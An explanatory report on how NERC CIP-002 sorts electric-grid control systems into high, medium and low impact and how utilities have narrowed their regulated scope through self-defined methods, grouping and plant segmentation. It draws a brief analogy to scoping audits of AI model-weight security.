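# Impact categorization under NERC CIP-002: how utilities reduce regulated scope, and what it implies for audits of AI model-weight security

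## How does CIP-002 sort utility systems into high, medium and low impact?

CIP-002 is one of the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the mandatory security rules for North America's Bulk Electric System (BES), which is the high-voltage transmission network and the larger generators on it. Utilities use CIP-002 to decide how much cybersecurity protection each relevant control system needs, by rating its impact as high, medium or low. The rating determines which requirements in the other CIP standards apply.

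Systems rated medium require patching schedules, vulnerability assessments and often background checks for everyone with access, while those rated low require only a short list of general controls. A utility can cut its obligations by changing how it builds, connects or describes its equipment. Some of these changes also make the grid safer, but others only reduce paperwork. People who design security audits for AI developers will face a similar problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who copies them run it. Someone has to decide which systems protect the weights, and the company being audited benefits from keeping that list short.

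### Who writes the rules and who applies them

In August 2005, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act and so created binding reliability standards for the grid, according to a 2026 notice from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US agency. In 2006, FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write the standards, which FERC reviews and approves. Either body can enforce an approved standard (FERC Order No. 919, 2026). NERC's registry held about 1,673 US entities in June 2025, according to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). They include plant owners, transmission companies and regional grid operators, and "utility" here covers all of them.

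Each utility applies CIP-002 to its own systems, and auditors review the result afterwards. Neither NERC nor FERC rates the systems in advance. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the next version of the standard, requires a utility to go through its control centers, substations, power plants, restoration facilities and certain protection schemes, and to identify what each contains. A designated executive or a delegate must approve the outcome at least once every 15 calendar months, even if the utility has found nothing to rate. A dated list is acceptable evidence. The utility must keep its evidence for three calendar years and may be asked for it by NERC or by one of the Regional Entities, which monitor compliance alongside NERC.

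The standard also grades the severity of violations by counting the systems that a utility missed or placed in too low a category. It does not list rating a system too high as a violation. For a utility with 100 or fewer high- and medium-impact systems, up to five missed or underrated systems fall in the lowest of four severity levels. A utility with five medium-impact systems could therefore rate all five as low and still be in that level, although NERC assigns the requirement a high risk factor.

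### From a device to a BES Cyber System

The utility first identifies which of its devices are Cyber Assets, which NERC defines as programmable electronic devices, including their hardware, software and data. A digital relay that trips a circuit breaker qualifies, but an old electromechanical relay that does the same job by magnetic force is excluded because it is not programmable. Many other devices are harder to classify because NERC never defined "programmable". The consultant Tom Alrich, in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, counts this among the biggest problems that utilities discovered in version 5 of the standards after FERC had approved it, by which time the drafters had received over 1,000 pages of comments.

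Under the next test, a device is a BES Cyber Asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid relies on. Certrec's *NERC Terminology Glossary* reproduces the glossary wording, under which the 15 minutes run from the device's "required operation, misoperation, or non-operation", not from the intrusion. A relay therefore still meets the test if malware sits in it for a year before tripping a line. A server that only archives old meter readings would normally fail the test, since stopping it doesn't affect the grid.

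A utility cannot argue that a second transformer would carry the load if an attacker disabled the first, because the definition does not let utilities count backup equipment when they assess impact. The rule makes sense for cyberattacks, which can hit two identical devices at once.

The utility then groups its BES Cyber Assets into BES Cyber Systems, each of which performs one or more reliability tasks. The utility decides how to group them. It can treat every relay in a substation as a separate system or all of them as one, as long as each BES Cyber Asset belongs to at least one system.

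Utilities do not have to categorize all their equipment. CIP-002 exempts systems that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already regulates under a cybersecurity plan, and the communication links between separate secured networks.

### The Attachment 1 criteria

Attachment 1 of the standard sets out the criteria for rating a BES Cyber System as high, medium or low impact. Many are bright-line criteria, meaning fixed tests, such as a plant's size in megawatts, that leave no room for a utility's own judgement of risk. NERC first included specific criteria in version 4, which its board approved in January 2011. Before that, utilities had decided for themselves which assets were critical.

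Strictly, the rating belongs to the computer system, not the building around it. But the rating depends on the physical asset where the system sits or with which it is associated, so people in the industry still speak of "medium-impact substations", as *CIP low impact from the ground up* by ReliabilityFirst, one of the Regional Entities, points out.

Only control centers and their backups can hold high-impact systems. The criteria cover:

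- every control center of a Reliability Coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide region;
- control centers from which a Balancing Authority, which matches supply to demand, handles at least 3,000 MW of generation in one interconnected grid, or certain critical assets;
- control centers of transmission companies that serve at least one asset meeting any of seven medium-impact criteria, among them both voltage tests for substations;
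- control centers of generator operators that serve at least one plant meeting any of four medium-impact criteria, such as the 1,500 MW test.

The last two entries make a control center's high rating depend on the medium criteria. A transmission company whose substations all stay below those criteria may keep its control center out of the high tier, but a single substation that meets them can be enough to move the control center into it.

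The medium tier has thirteen criteria. These matter most for questions of scope:

- **Large plants.** A plant of 1,500 MW or more meets the criterion, but only those systems count that could, within 15 minutes, affect units adding up to 1,500 MW. This condition opens the way to segmentation, the division of a plant's controls so that no single system reaches the limit.
- **Substations at 500 kV or higher.** Voltage alone settles the matter.
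- **Substations between 200 and 499 kV.** The rating depends on a weighted count of lines and on the number of neighboring stations.
- **Smaller control centers.** Those that manage 1,500 MW of generation are medium if they are not already high.
- **Designated facilities.** A planner or Reliability Coordinator can name a plant or substation as critical to the limits within which operators must run the grid. The owner does not make this decision.

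Other medium criteria cover equipment such as automatic schemes that can disconnect 300 MW or more of customer load.

Parts of the same substation can have different impact ratings. In an example from Alrich (2014), a substation has a 500 kV line and a 135 kV line. The 500 kV line and its associated systems are medium impact, while the systems for the 135 kV line are low impact.

All other BES Cyber Systems are low impact. In Order No. 791, which approved the three-tier scheme in 2013, FERC described low as the minimum rating, so every BES Cyber System has one. The low tier includes ordinary substations and smaller plants. It also includes blackstart resources, the generators that can start without outside power and that a restoration plan relies on after a blackout, unless another criterion puts them in a higher tier. The utility must identify each site that contains a low-impact system,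 but need not list the systems themselves.

"Low" describes only the effect on the wider grid. ReliabilityFirst gives the example of the substation that serves Heathrow Airport, where a transformer fire cut the airport's power for 18 hours and disrupted air traffic around the world. Under the North American criteria, that substation would probably have been low impact.

### How one line changes a substation's rating

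For substations between 200 and 499 kV, criterion 2.5 assigns points to each transmission line that runs to another substation. A line of 200 to 299 kV gets 700 points, and a line of 300 to 499 kV gets 1,300. Lines below 200 kV get none. Neither do lines at 500 kV and above, because the separate 500 kV criterion already covers them. A substation is medium impact if its total exceeds 3,000 and it connects at 200 kV or higher to at least three other substations.

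Take a substation with one 345 kV line and two 230 kV lines, each to a different neighbor:

1,300 + 700 + 700 = 2,700

The station has its three neighbors but too few points, so its systems are low impact. The utility now builds a second 345 kV line:

2,700 + 1,300 = 4,000

The systems associated with the station's 200–499 kV equipment are now medium impact. If the utility's control center had no other asset that met the listed criteria, it has also become high impact.

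A substation can score enough points for medium impact and still be low impact because it connects to too few neighbors. For example, a substation with three 345 kV lines scores 3,900 points, but if two of those lines run to the same neighbor, it connects to only two other substations and remains low impact.

No station lands close to the 3,000-point threshold, since the nearest possible totals are 2,800 (four 230 kV lines) and 3,300 (two 345 kV lines and one 230 kV line). The main advantage of a bright-line threshold is that an auditor can check the sum from a network diagram. But the sum is a crude measure of importance, because a heavily loaded 345 kV line and a nearly idle one both count for 1,300 points.

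### What each rating requires

How many of the CIP requirements apply depends on two network terms. An Electronic Security Perimeter is the logical border around a network to which BES Cyber Systems connect by a routable protocol, such as the Internet Protocol (IP). External Routable Connectivity means two-way access to a system from outside that perimeter over such a protocol. The table compares the main duties under CIP-003 through CIP-011.

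| Duty | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Identify each system | Identify each system | Identify each site with a low-impact system |
| Staff | Background checks, training | Same, but only with External Routable Connectivity | Security awareness |
| Remote access by users | Intermediate system, encryption, multi-factor login | Same, but only with External Routable Connectivity | Limit network traffic to what is necessary; controls on vendors' access |
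| Security patches | Check for new ones every 35 days | Same | None |
| Vulnerability assessment | Every 15 months, with an active test every 36 | Every 15 months | None |
| Incident response | Plan, tested every 15 months | Same | Plan, tested every 36 months |

The requirements drop most between medium and low impact. Low-impact systems fall almost entirely under CIP-003, whose current version, CIP-003-9, took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026). FERC has since approved a further version, CIP-003-11, which FERC (2026) describes as strengthening protection for low-impact systems. FERC estimated that the new version would cost a small utility about $34,000, including three years of paperwork.

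The requirements for medium-impact systems also depend on whether they have External Routable Connectivity. For example, two utilities may have identical medium-impact substations, except that engineers reach the relays in one over an IP network, while the other has only a serial link, which is not routable. Both utilities must track patches, assess vulnerabilities and plan for incidents, but only the one with the IP network must run background checks on people with access and apply the full controls on remote users. A utility can therefore avoid a good part of its medium-impact duties without changing the rating. What counts as routable access has been disputed.

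The difference will grow on October 1, 2028, when CIP-015-1 becomes enforceable. This standard requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their secured networks. It covers high-impact systems and those medium-impact systems that have External Routable Connectivity.

### Associated systems and shared perimeters

A high or medium rating also affects equipment that would not get one by itself, because many CIP requirements apply to a BES Cyber System "and its associated" devices. There are three kinds of associated devices. Electronic Access Control or Monitoring Systems include the firewalls and login servers that protect the network. Physical Access Control Systems include the controllers for badge readers. Protected Cyber Assets are other devices on the same network, such as a printer or an engineer's workstation.

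Protected Cyber Assets take the rating of the highest-rated BES Cyber System in their perimeter. NERC's *CIP V5 Definitions* (2012) defines them as any devices in the perimeter that are not part of that system, including those that would be low impact elsewhere. In Alrich's substation, the relays for the 135 kV line are low impact by themselves, but the utility must protect them to the medium standard if it puts them on the same routable network as the relays for the 500 kV line, inside one perimeter. The definition excludes devices that connect for 30 consecutive days or less for tasks such as data transfer or a vulnerability assessment.

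The reason for the rule is that an intruder who takes over the weakest device on a network can try to reach the strongest from there. The rule also gives utilities a financial reason to separate their networks, and separation often improves security as well as reducing costs. For example, moving the 135 kV relays to their own network removes them from medium-impact scope and also removes a path to the 500 kV relays, as long as the separation is real.

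### The version in force

Utilities currently work under CIP-002-5.1a, which FERC approved in December 2016. FERC approved the replacement standard, CIP-002-8, on March 19, 2026, and published the order in the Federal Register five days later. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) lists CIP-002-8 as enforceable from July 1, 2028.

That date comes from CIP-002-7, an intermediate version. NERC's plan for CIP-002-8 gave utilities only about three months, but CIP-002-8 cannot take effect before CIP-002-7 does. FERC approved CIP-002-7 on the same day as CIP-002-8, as one of 11 standards revised to accommodate virtual machines. Those standards take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter that falls 24 months after FERC's order became effective on May 26, 2026. CIP-002-7 will retire immediately before CIP-002-8 begins. Utilities may adopt the virtualization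 standards early, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), so some may change over before 2028.

CIP-002-8 keeps the 1,500 MW, 500 kV and weighted-line tests. The main changes concern transmission control centers. Some transmission owners operate switches remotely on another company's instructions, and the industry disagreed about whether an owner that lacked "authority" could still have "control". The new definition, in NERC's *CIP-002-8 Redline To Last Approved*, requires only the capability to control transmission facilities at two or more locations in real time.

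The second change allows smaller control centers to be rated low impact. CIP-002-5.1a rates every Transmission Operator's control center at least medium. Under the new criterion 2.12, a control center that is not already high is medium only if the lines it monitors and controls total more than 6,000 points. The weights match those for substations, with 250 points for each line of 100 to 199 kV and 100 points for each line below that. A center with twenty 138 kV lines (5,000 points) and two 230 kV lines (1,400 points) scores 6,400 and is medium.

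However, if the total is below 12,000, the company may exclude one contiguous group of lines that operates below 300 kV and exported no more than 75 MWh in any hour of the past year, not counting emergencies. NERC intends this exclusion for local networks that mainly serve customers. If ten of the 138 kV lines formed such a group, the center's score would fall to 3,900 and its systems would be low impact.

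NERC based the 6,000-point threshold on a field test of 22 entities, some scoring above the threshold and some below. According to FERC's summary, the test found no effect on the grid that would merit a medium rating for any of them. That supports moving small control centers down a tier, but it doesn't show why the threshold should be 6,000. The consumer group Public Citizen intervened in the FERC case, but no one filed comments or protests, so the threshold went uncontested.

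## What happened when utilities decided for themselves which assets were critical?

Under the first three versions of CIP-002, each utility wrote its own test for which assets were critical. Most utilities named none, and NERC eventually concluded that their tests were missing assets that mattered. The fixed criteria of Attachment 1 replaced this system.

### How the self-written methods worked

FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008, in Order No. 706. CIP-002-1 had two stages. A utility first identified its critical assets, which NERC defined as facilities, systems and equipment whose loss or degradation would affect the reliability or operability of the BES. To find them, the utility wrote a "risk-based assessment methodology" and applied it every year. The standard listed the kinds of asset the method had to consider, including control centers, substations, power plants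 and equipment for restoring the grid after a blackout, but let the utility set the criteria.

The utility then listed its critical cyber assets, meaning the programmable devices and networks that its critical assets needed in order to run reliably. Only devices with a routable protocol or dial-up access could qualify. A senior manager or a delegate had to approve both lists each year.

FERC described this process as a filter, because it determined whether a utility had to comply with the other seven standards. Either list could be empty, and a utility with no critical cyber assets had little more to do than repeat the process the following year. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) estimated the yearly paperwork at 1,920 hours for a utility with at least one critical cyber asset and 120 hours for a utility with none. At FERC's assumed rate of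 $96 an hour, the paperwork would cost about $184,000 and $11,500 respectively, excluding security equipment.

The penalty rules gave utilities little reason to look harder for critical assets. Version 3 set a severity level for a utility that had no list of critical assets, but none for a utility whose list left out an asset that belonged there. NERC kept this wording when it proposed version 4, and FERC made NERC add the word "complete".

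### What FERC expected in 2008

Grid planners design the network to keep running after it loses any single element, a principle known as N minus 1. A utility that applied this principle to its own assets could honestly conclude that none was critical, since the grid would survive the loss of any one of them. The generating company U.S. Power told FERC that any plant owner in New England could logically reach this conclusion because the region had spare capacity, unless the plant was known to be needed locally.

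In Order No. 706, FERC rejected this reasoning, writing that N minus 1 would lead to the "nonsensical result" that no plant or substation needed protection from cyberattack. An attacker can strike several assets at once, or disable one long enough that others fail before it returns to service. FERC also told NERC to make utilities consider the misuse of control systems as well as their loss. If one control system runs several plants, an attacker who takes it over can shut them all down, even if no single plant would count as critical.

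Some commenters expected utilities to list too few critical assets. The ISA99 Team, from a group that writes security standards for industrial control systems, pointed out that CIP-002 set no limit on the risk a utility could accept. The consultancy Applied Control Solutions said that utilities were already reporting too few assets because their methods addressed reliability rather than cyberattack. FERC shared the concern but found "no evidence" at that point that utilities would identify too few.

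FERC let owners identify their own critical assets, but its main safeguard was to be outside review. It ordered NERC to develop a process for another body with a view of the whole region to review and approve each list. Arkansas Electric supported the idea because it preferred an early check to a penalty after an audit. NERC opposed it and asked FERC to give the existing audits and self-certifications time to work. A committee from the southeastern region said that regional staff would have no basis for judging a list that contained only asset names.

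Ontario's grid operator saw a conflict of interest, since a Regional Entity that had approved a list might be reluctant to find fault with it in a later investigation. Other commenters worried about confidentiality, because a list of a utility's most critical assets is useful to an attacker and some Canadian utilities could not legally share security information with US authorities. FERC ordered the review anyway and refused to make it voluntary, because the list determined whether all the other requirements applied.

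FERC initially wanted the standard to require utilities to be able to show why they had chosen or left out specific assets. Entergy replied that many utilities operate hundreds of substations and thousands of pieces of field equipment, and that defending each exclusion would be onerous. FERC settled for the written method and its yearly results.

### The survey and the Assante letter

The evidence that FERC lacked came 15 months later, on April 7, 2009, when NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry shortly before compliance audits began. NERC had asked utilities to certify their own compliance for July to December 2008, and the letter discussed the results. In *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, Assante (2009) reported that 31% of separate companies had named at least one critical asset and 23% at least one critical cyber asset. The share that had named a critical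 asset was 29% among owners and operators of generation and under 63% among transmission owners.

Assante offered innocent explanations for the low overall share. Most of the smaller companies on NERC's registry own nothing that deserves the highest priority, he wrote, so the low share was partly a sign that the standard was directing effort to the right places. He also acknowledged that people who plan for the loss of one element at a time will regard few assets as critical.

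Assante was more concerned about the generation and transmission figures, which suggested to him that some qualifying assets were missing from the lists. In two groups of utilities from the standards' rollout plan, 73% had reported no critical assets. He said NERC would examine whether it was possible that none of the utilities reporting no critical assets owned anything whose loss would affect the grid.

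Assante mainly argued that utilities were considering the wrong kind of failure. Engineers plan for equipment that breaks unexpectedly, such as a single digital relay in a substation. An intelligent attacker can remotely manipulate every device in the substation, or the devices in several substations, at once. The attacker can also make equipment operate incorrectly, which may damage connected generators. Assante noted that similar failures without an attacker had caused disturbances in the previous five years, sometimes over wide areas.

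Assante suspected that some utilities had used an "add in" approach, in which they assumed that nothing was critical and then looked for exceptions. He suggested a "rule out" approach, in which every asset is treated as critical until the utility shows otherwise. He asked utilities to review their methods, and expected the numbers to change in the next survey and once audits began.

The percentages in the letter are weak evidence of how many critical assets utilities left out, because they count companies rather than assets. A town utility with one substation counts as much as a company with 20 large plants, and a company that named only one of its 20 plants as critical counts the same as one that named all 20.

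### From guidance to uniform criteria

NERC first tried to improve the utilities' methods. Its *Security Guideline for the Electricity Sector* (2009), which took effect that September, advised utilities to assume that an attack would succeed and assess only the consequences. It also advised them to evaluate generating units together if the units shared a control system. A footnote warned against criteria that excluded all generation, presumably because NERC thought some utilities might use them. But the guideline was not binding, and it appeared 20 months after FERC had approved the standard.

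In NERC's survey for 2009, utilities classed only half of the substations at 300 kV and above as critical. NERC (2011) told FERC that utilities generally agreed on the importance of control centers and blackstart units, but that results varied by generator output and region. NERC also reviewed the methods of utilities of different sizes and concluded that they generally did not identify all critical assets.

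In February 2011, NERC asked FERC to approve version 4, which replaced utilities' own methods with 17 uniform criteria. The criteria included the 1,500 MW and 500 kV tests that CIP-002 still uses, and they made every blackstart resource named in a restoration plan critical. FERC approved version 4 in April 2012 in Order No. 761.

FERC had two main reasons for preferring this approach. Auditors would find it easier to check every utility against one list than to judge a different method at each company. And because utilities' networks are connected, a company with a weak method could put a stricter neighbor's systems at risk.

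Uniform criteria also served part of the purpose of the outside review FERC had wanted. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) accepted that such criteria might make external approval of the lists unnecessary, depending on how much discretion later versions left to utilities.

### How the counts changed

Before FERC ruled, NERC surveyed utilities about the effect of the new criteria. The table shows the main increases, as FERC summarized them in 2011.

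| Assets classed as critical | Version 3 | Version 4 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Control centers | 425 | 553 |
| Substations at 500 kV and above | 270 | 437 |
| Share of substations at 300 kV and above | 50% | 70% |

The version 4 figures are the utilities' forecasts. Full compliance was not due until April 2014, and by then FERC had approved version 5 in Order No. 791, *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013).

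The new total was 553 control centers, about three-quarters of those in the survey. Of these, 532 had critical cyber assets and 21 had none. Those 21 and the 201 that did not meet the criteria, 222 in all, had no legal duty to apply cybersecurity measures, although FERC had written in 2008 that it could hardly imagine a transmission operator's control center that was not critical.

Labeling a blackstart resource critical did not by itself bring its controls under the other CIP standards, which applied only to critical cyber assets. Utilities expected 234 blackstart resources to be critical and have critical cyber assets, and another 273 to be critical but have none. They left 35 more off the list of critical assets, even though version 4 covered every blackstart resource in a restoration plan. NERC thought confusion over the term might explain some of these omissions.

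Coverage also fell in some categories. The criteria covered many more plants above 1,500 MVA (a unit of generator capacity close to the megawatt) but fewer generators below 300 MVA. The number of generation and blackstart resources with critical cyber assets also fell. FERC reported these decreases but not their size. The criteria partly explain the drop in generation, since a small plant that a utility had once judged critical might now fall below every threshold.

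FERC's staff also estimated that 12 of 1,501 utilities would acquire their first critical cyber asset under version 4. This was a rough assumption rather than a survey result. If it was close to right, Assante's 23% was not far from the share of companies that the new criteria would cover, and most of the newly critical assets would have belonged to utilities that already had others on their lists.

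### Why were assets missing?

The count of the largest substations is the clearest sign that utilities had identified too few critical assets. Utilities had named 270 as critical, while the new criteria covered 437. The two numbers come from separate NERC filings, so the difference of 167 is approximate. Treating that difference as missed assets also requires accepting NERC's view that every substation at 500 kV matters, which some utilities disputed. NERC's review of the utilities' methods doesn't rely on that threshold, and together with the count it makes a good case that utilities overlooked important assets.

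They do not show that utilities did so on purpose. Utilities had a motive, since FERC estimated that an empty list saved 1,800 hours of paperwork a year, but an honest utility could have produced the same list. N minus 1 was standard practice in planning, and NERC's guideline did not exist when utilities drew up their first lists. Small companies also had trouble judging their own importance. Before FERC issued Order No. 706, American Municipal Power-Ohio told it that small generators had only a limited view of the wider grid, and asked for Regional Entities to take the first step in identifying critical assets.

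The categories in which coverage fell are also evidence that utilities cared about more than reducing their obligations. Under version 3, they had named generators and blackstart units that the bright-line criteria would not have required them to protect, and had accepted the full set of duties for some of them.

Some utilities may still have chosen methods that kept the list short. The surveys covered what utilities had identified, and the published totals do not show why any particular asset was missing. A written reason for each exclusion might have helped distinguish mistakes from avoidance, but FERC had decided in 2008 not to require one.

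### The objection that size is not criticality

Most of the 28 parties that commented on version 4 supported it, but NV Energy and Hydro-Québec did not. Hydro-Québec argued that the criteria selected assets by voltage and megawatts without assessing whether the grid depended on them. It wanted FERC to consider letting utilities continue to use their own risk assessments alongside the fixed criteria.

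NV Energy said the 500 kV criterion would cover its radial facilities, which branch off the main network and are not part of a through route. It considered these facilities inessential to the wider grid. For substations at 300 kV and above, version 4 counted connections to other stations, and NV Energy said this count alone could not establish importance. It also saw no technical basis for the 1,500 MW threshold. In its view, utilities would spend money protecting facilities that offered only marginal value against a widespread attack.

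FERC answered that NERC had explained its numbers. For example, NERC had derived the 1,500 MW figure from the reserves that grid operators hold against sudden losses of generation. The law required FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, and FERC accepted the explanation. It added that version 4 would protect more of the assets that clearly needed it, including control centers, and that it worried the criteria covered too little.

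This reply answers the charge that the thresholds were arbitrary, but it leaves the objection about individual assets mostly unanswered. A radial 500 kV line may well matter less than a busy 345 kV line, and a test based on voltage cannot account for the difference. Given what NERC had found in the utilities' own methods, FERC reasonably chose a rule that would misjudge some assets over a system in which each utility made its own errors and an auditor had to study each utility's method to find them.

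The choice of bright lines restricted regulators too. Version 3 had let a utility add any asset it thought appropriate. NERC's drafters considered keeping such a provision but decided against it. The Regional Entity for the Southwest Power Pool wanted it restored, and industry associations replied that exceptions would undermine the consistency of the criteria. In Order No. 761, FERC ruled that utilities could voluntarily protect assets outside the bright lines, but that FERC, NERC and the Regional Entities could not add them to the mandatory list.

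FERC wanted later versions to be less rigid, so it told NERC to develop provisions for a limited form of review. If an incident showed that a system mattered more than anyone had thought, or if someone discovered a new vulnerability, NERC, a Regional Entity or another third party should be able to change that system's classification from then on.

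## How can a power plant above 1,500 MW have only low-impact systems?

The fixed criteria ended most arguments about which plants were critical, but under criterion 2.1, the 1,500 MW test for power plants, owners of the largest plants can still change how their systems are categorized through engineering. If an owner divides the controls finely enough, every BES Cyber System in a very large plant can be low impact. Engineers call this segmentation or a "unit split".

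### The two tests in criterion 2.1

For the first test, which applies to the plant as a whole, the owner adds up the generating units at one location, using their highest rated net output from the previous 12 calendar months. Units count together only if they feed the same Interconnection, one of the large grids whose generators all run in step. This rarely matters, but *“Low Impact 1500+MW Plants” and other Fairy Stories* (Alrich, 2015) mentions a plant in Wyoming with some units on the Western grid and others on the Eastern. If a plant like that had 1,000 MW on each grid, it would not meet the 1,500 MW threshold despite its total of 2,000 MW.

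If the total reaches 1,500 MW, the owner applies a second test to each control system. A system is medium impact if several units share it and it could, within 15 minutes, harm the reliable operation of any combination of units totaling 1,500 MW or more. So the owner must consider the largest group of units that each system could affect. The plant's other BES Cyber Systems are low impact unless they meet a different criterion.

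NERC introduced this condition in version 4. FERC's staff asked NERC to explain why it had chosen 15 minutes in a letter of April 2011, *Proposed Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards, Version 4* (2011). A time limit makes practical sense, since a plant that loses output slowly gives grid operators time to start other generators. But with a fixed limit, a system that would take 20 minutes to shut down 2,000 MW does not get the medium rating.

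### Where 1,500 MW came from

NERC's drafters looked at grid operators' contingency reserves across Balancing Authorities in all regions and took the 1,500 MW figure from the most significant ones. If a plant smaller than that trips, the reserves should cover the loss. The logic is weaker for an area with less than 1,500 MW in reserve, which could run short after a smaller loss unless its neighbors helped.

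Using federal energy data, NERC estimated that the criterion would cover about 146 generators with 29% of US generating capacity. FERC's staff asked whether "generators" meant single units or whole sites. NERC almost certainly meant sites. The United States had roughly 1,000,000 MW of capacity at the time, so 146 generators with 29% of it would average about 2,000 MW each, more than any single US unit produces.

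The 29% refers to the plants that pass the first test. It does not measure how much capacity depends on medium-impact systems, because a plant can pass the first test without having any system that passes the second. When an owner segments a plant, medium-impact requirements protect less generation, but the 29% stays the same.

### A plant with four units

A hypothetical plant has four gas-fired units of 500 MW each, for a total of 2,000 MW. One control system runs all four until the owner replaces it with two separate systems, each running two units. The table shows how the second test applies to both arrangements and to two kinds of supporting equipment.

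| Control system | Capacity it could affect within 15 minutes | Rating under criterion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One system for all four units | 2,000 MW | Medium |
| Separate system for units 1 and 2 | 1,000 MW | Low |
| Separate system for units 3 and 4 | 1,000 MW | Low |
| Gas-supply controller for all four units | 2,000 MW | Medium |
| Coal handling, if the units burned coal and held hours of fuel | None | Not medium |

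The owner has to divide the units evenly. If one system ran three units and the other ran one, the larger system would control exactly 1,500 MW and would still be medium impact.

The gas-supply controller remains medium-impact after the split because all four units would stop soon after losing their fuel. The owner has to keep it on its own network, or the two unit systems would need medium-level protection anyway as Protected Cyber Assets. The owner could instead give each pair of units its own gas controls, which would leave the plant with no medium-impact systems.

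Coal handling is treated differently because the plant stores fuel. If the conveyors stop while each unit has several hours of coal in its bunker, output does not change within 15 minutes. The conveyor controls may fall outside CIP-002, since the definition of a BES Cyber Asset contains the same 15-minute limit. An owner who relies on this has to be sure that the bunkers hold enough coal and that the controls cannot disrupt the units within 15 minutes in some other way.

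### Why a firewall does not separate two units

Criterion 2.1 depends on what a system can do to the units by any route, so putting a firewall between two groups of controllers may not be enough to split them, because a firewall filters only network traffic.

Controllers also exchange signals over ordinary wires, often as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps that represents a reading or a command. A firewall has no effect on these signals. According to *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012), a post on control-system security specialist Dale Peterson's website, the owner has to trace such cables back to the controllers and check whether any of them could bring down 1,500 MW. The post names breakers, vibration monitoring, switchyard controls and fuel control as likely problems.

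The owner must then check the control logic. Suppose the signals from the plant's shared water supply run to the controller for unit 1 because it was the nearest one when the plant was built. If the other three units depend on that controller for their water, the system that supposedly runs only units 1 and 2 can affect all four. Instrument air, the compressed air that operates valves throughout a plant, can create the same dependency.

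People and tools can also connect the two halves. If engineers use one workstation to program all four units, and the firewall lets its traffic through, an intruder who takes over the workstation can reach every unit. The workstation is then a shared system, even if the firewall blocks all other traffic.

Removing these dependencies means rerouting cables and rewriting logic. Conventional power plants have long benefited from bringing all their controls into one system, where any signal can be used for any purpose, and a split gives up some of that flexibility. *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* describes the choice as trading an expensive but predictable compliance program for an engineering analysis with no clear end. If one shared system remains after the split, the owner still needs much of the program, including security tools, trained staff and audits. According to the post, the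 main gains are therefore likely at plants with few shared dependencies or few digital controls, which the CIP standards would have affected little anyway.

Alrich was more optimistic three years later. He thought segmentation was worthwhile for most owners of such plants, because full medium-level compliance would be very expensive at sites with so many devices. Neither he nor the earlier post gives cost figures. Whether segmentation is worthwhile probably depends on the plant, since rewiring an old site with interconnected controls is a much larger job than specifying separate systems for a new one.

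### Is segmentation a loophole?

Alrich disagreed with some people in the industry who had called the condition in criterion 2.1 a loophole. He asked readers to imagine several units of 300 to 600 MW, each with its own fence. Each would count as a separate plant, and none would be medium impact under the 1,500 MW test. If the owner replaced those fences with a single one around all the units, then without the condition, all their control systems would become medium impact, although only the fencing had changed. If the controls are fully separate, the grid loses the same amount of generation when one unit fails, however the units are fenced.

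The argument shows that NERC was consistent in treating separate units alike, whether or not they share a site, but not that the low rating is right in either case. It also assumes that the units are completely separate, which is hard to achieve in a real plant because of the wiring and shared logic.

Alrich also argued that segmentation leaves a plant without medium-impact systems but does not turn it into a low-impact plant, because the plant still meets criterion 2.1 until its capacity falls below 1,500 MW. He had heard otherwise from almost every compliance specialist who discussed the subject, and even from NERC staff.

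A generator operator's control center is high impact if it serves a plant that meets criterion 2.1, even if the systems inside the plant are segmented. Alrich thought this sensible, because someone who takes over the control center can presumably shut down all the units together, however well the owner has separated them on site. A reader replied that the point hardly mattered, since a center that runs several plants would be high impact anyway, but that is not always true. A center running five ordinary plants of 400 MW controls 2,000 MW and would normally be medium impact, but adding one segmented plant of 1,500 MW would make it high.

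The other consequence is that the owner has to prove the separation, and to prove it again at each review, at least once every 15 months. Alrich expected owners to need two kinds of evidence:

- network diagrams showing that the loss of any single network would not affect more than 1,500 MW
- engineering diagrams showing the same for the physical systems

Both have to be current, because a later change to the plant could reconnect systems the owner had separated. An auditor who finds the diagrams incomplete might also ask for a full list of the plant's BES Cyber Systems. Large coal plants sometimes have thousands of devices that do not communicate over IP and may not appear on any network diagram.

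CIP-002 does not require a list of low-impact systems, so an owner might refuse to provide one. Alrich argued that auditors would then presume the systems to be medium-impact until the owner showed otherwise. Criterion 2.1 contains no such presumption, and he admitted that he might be overstating how tough auditors would be. Still, an owner who doesn't know what systems the plant has will struggle to show that none of them can affect 1,500 MW. Gathering this evidence offsets some of the work that segmentation saves on security controls.

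### Does the owner have to consider several systems together?

The industry group EnergySec asked NERC what "shared BES Cyber Systems" means in Criterion 2.1. It wanted to know whether owners should evaluate each system individually or in groups, and how to form any groups. For example, if four separate systems each run one 500 MW unit, no single system can affect 1,500 MW, but the four together can affect 2,000 MW.

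NERC answered that owners should evaluate each system individually. NERC's *Interpretation of CIP-002-5.1, Requirement R1, Attachment 1, Criterion 2.1* (2016) defines a shared system as a discrete system that several generating units share. NERC relied mainly on the wording of the standard, which refers to "each" BES Cyber System and does not require utilities to group them. It also cited a lesson-learned document with examples of shared systems at power plants.

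NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) records that Austin Energy, the city utility in Austin, Texas, objected to the draft answer on individual evaluation. NERC kept its position and asked FERC to approve the interpretation in its *Petition for Interpretation of CIP-002-5.1a*. The interpretation became an appendix to the standard, and NERC's *CIP-002-7 Technical Rationale* (2021) describes a proposal to write it into criterion 2.1 itself.

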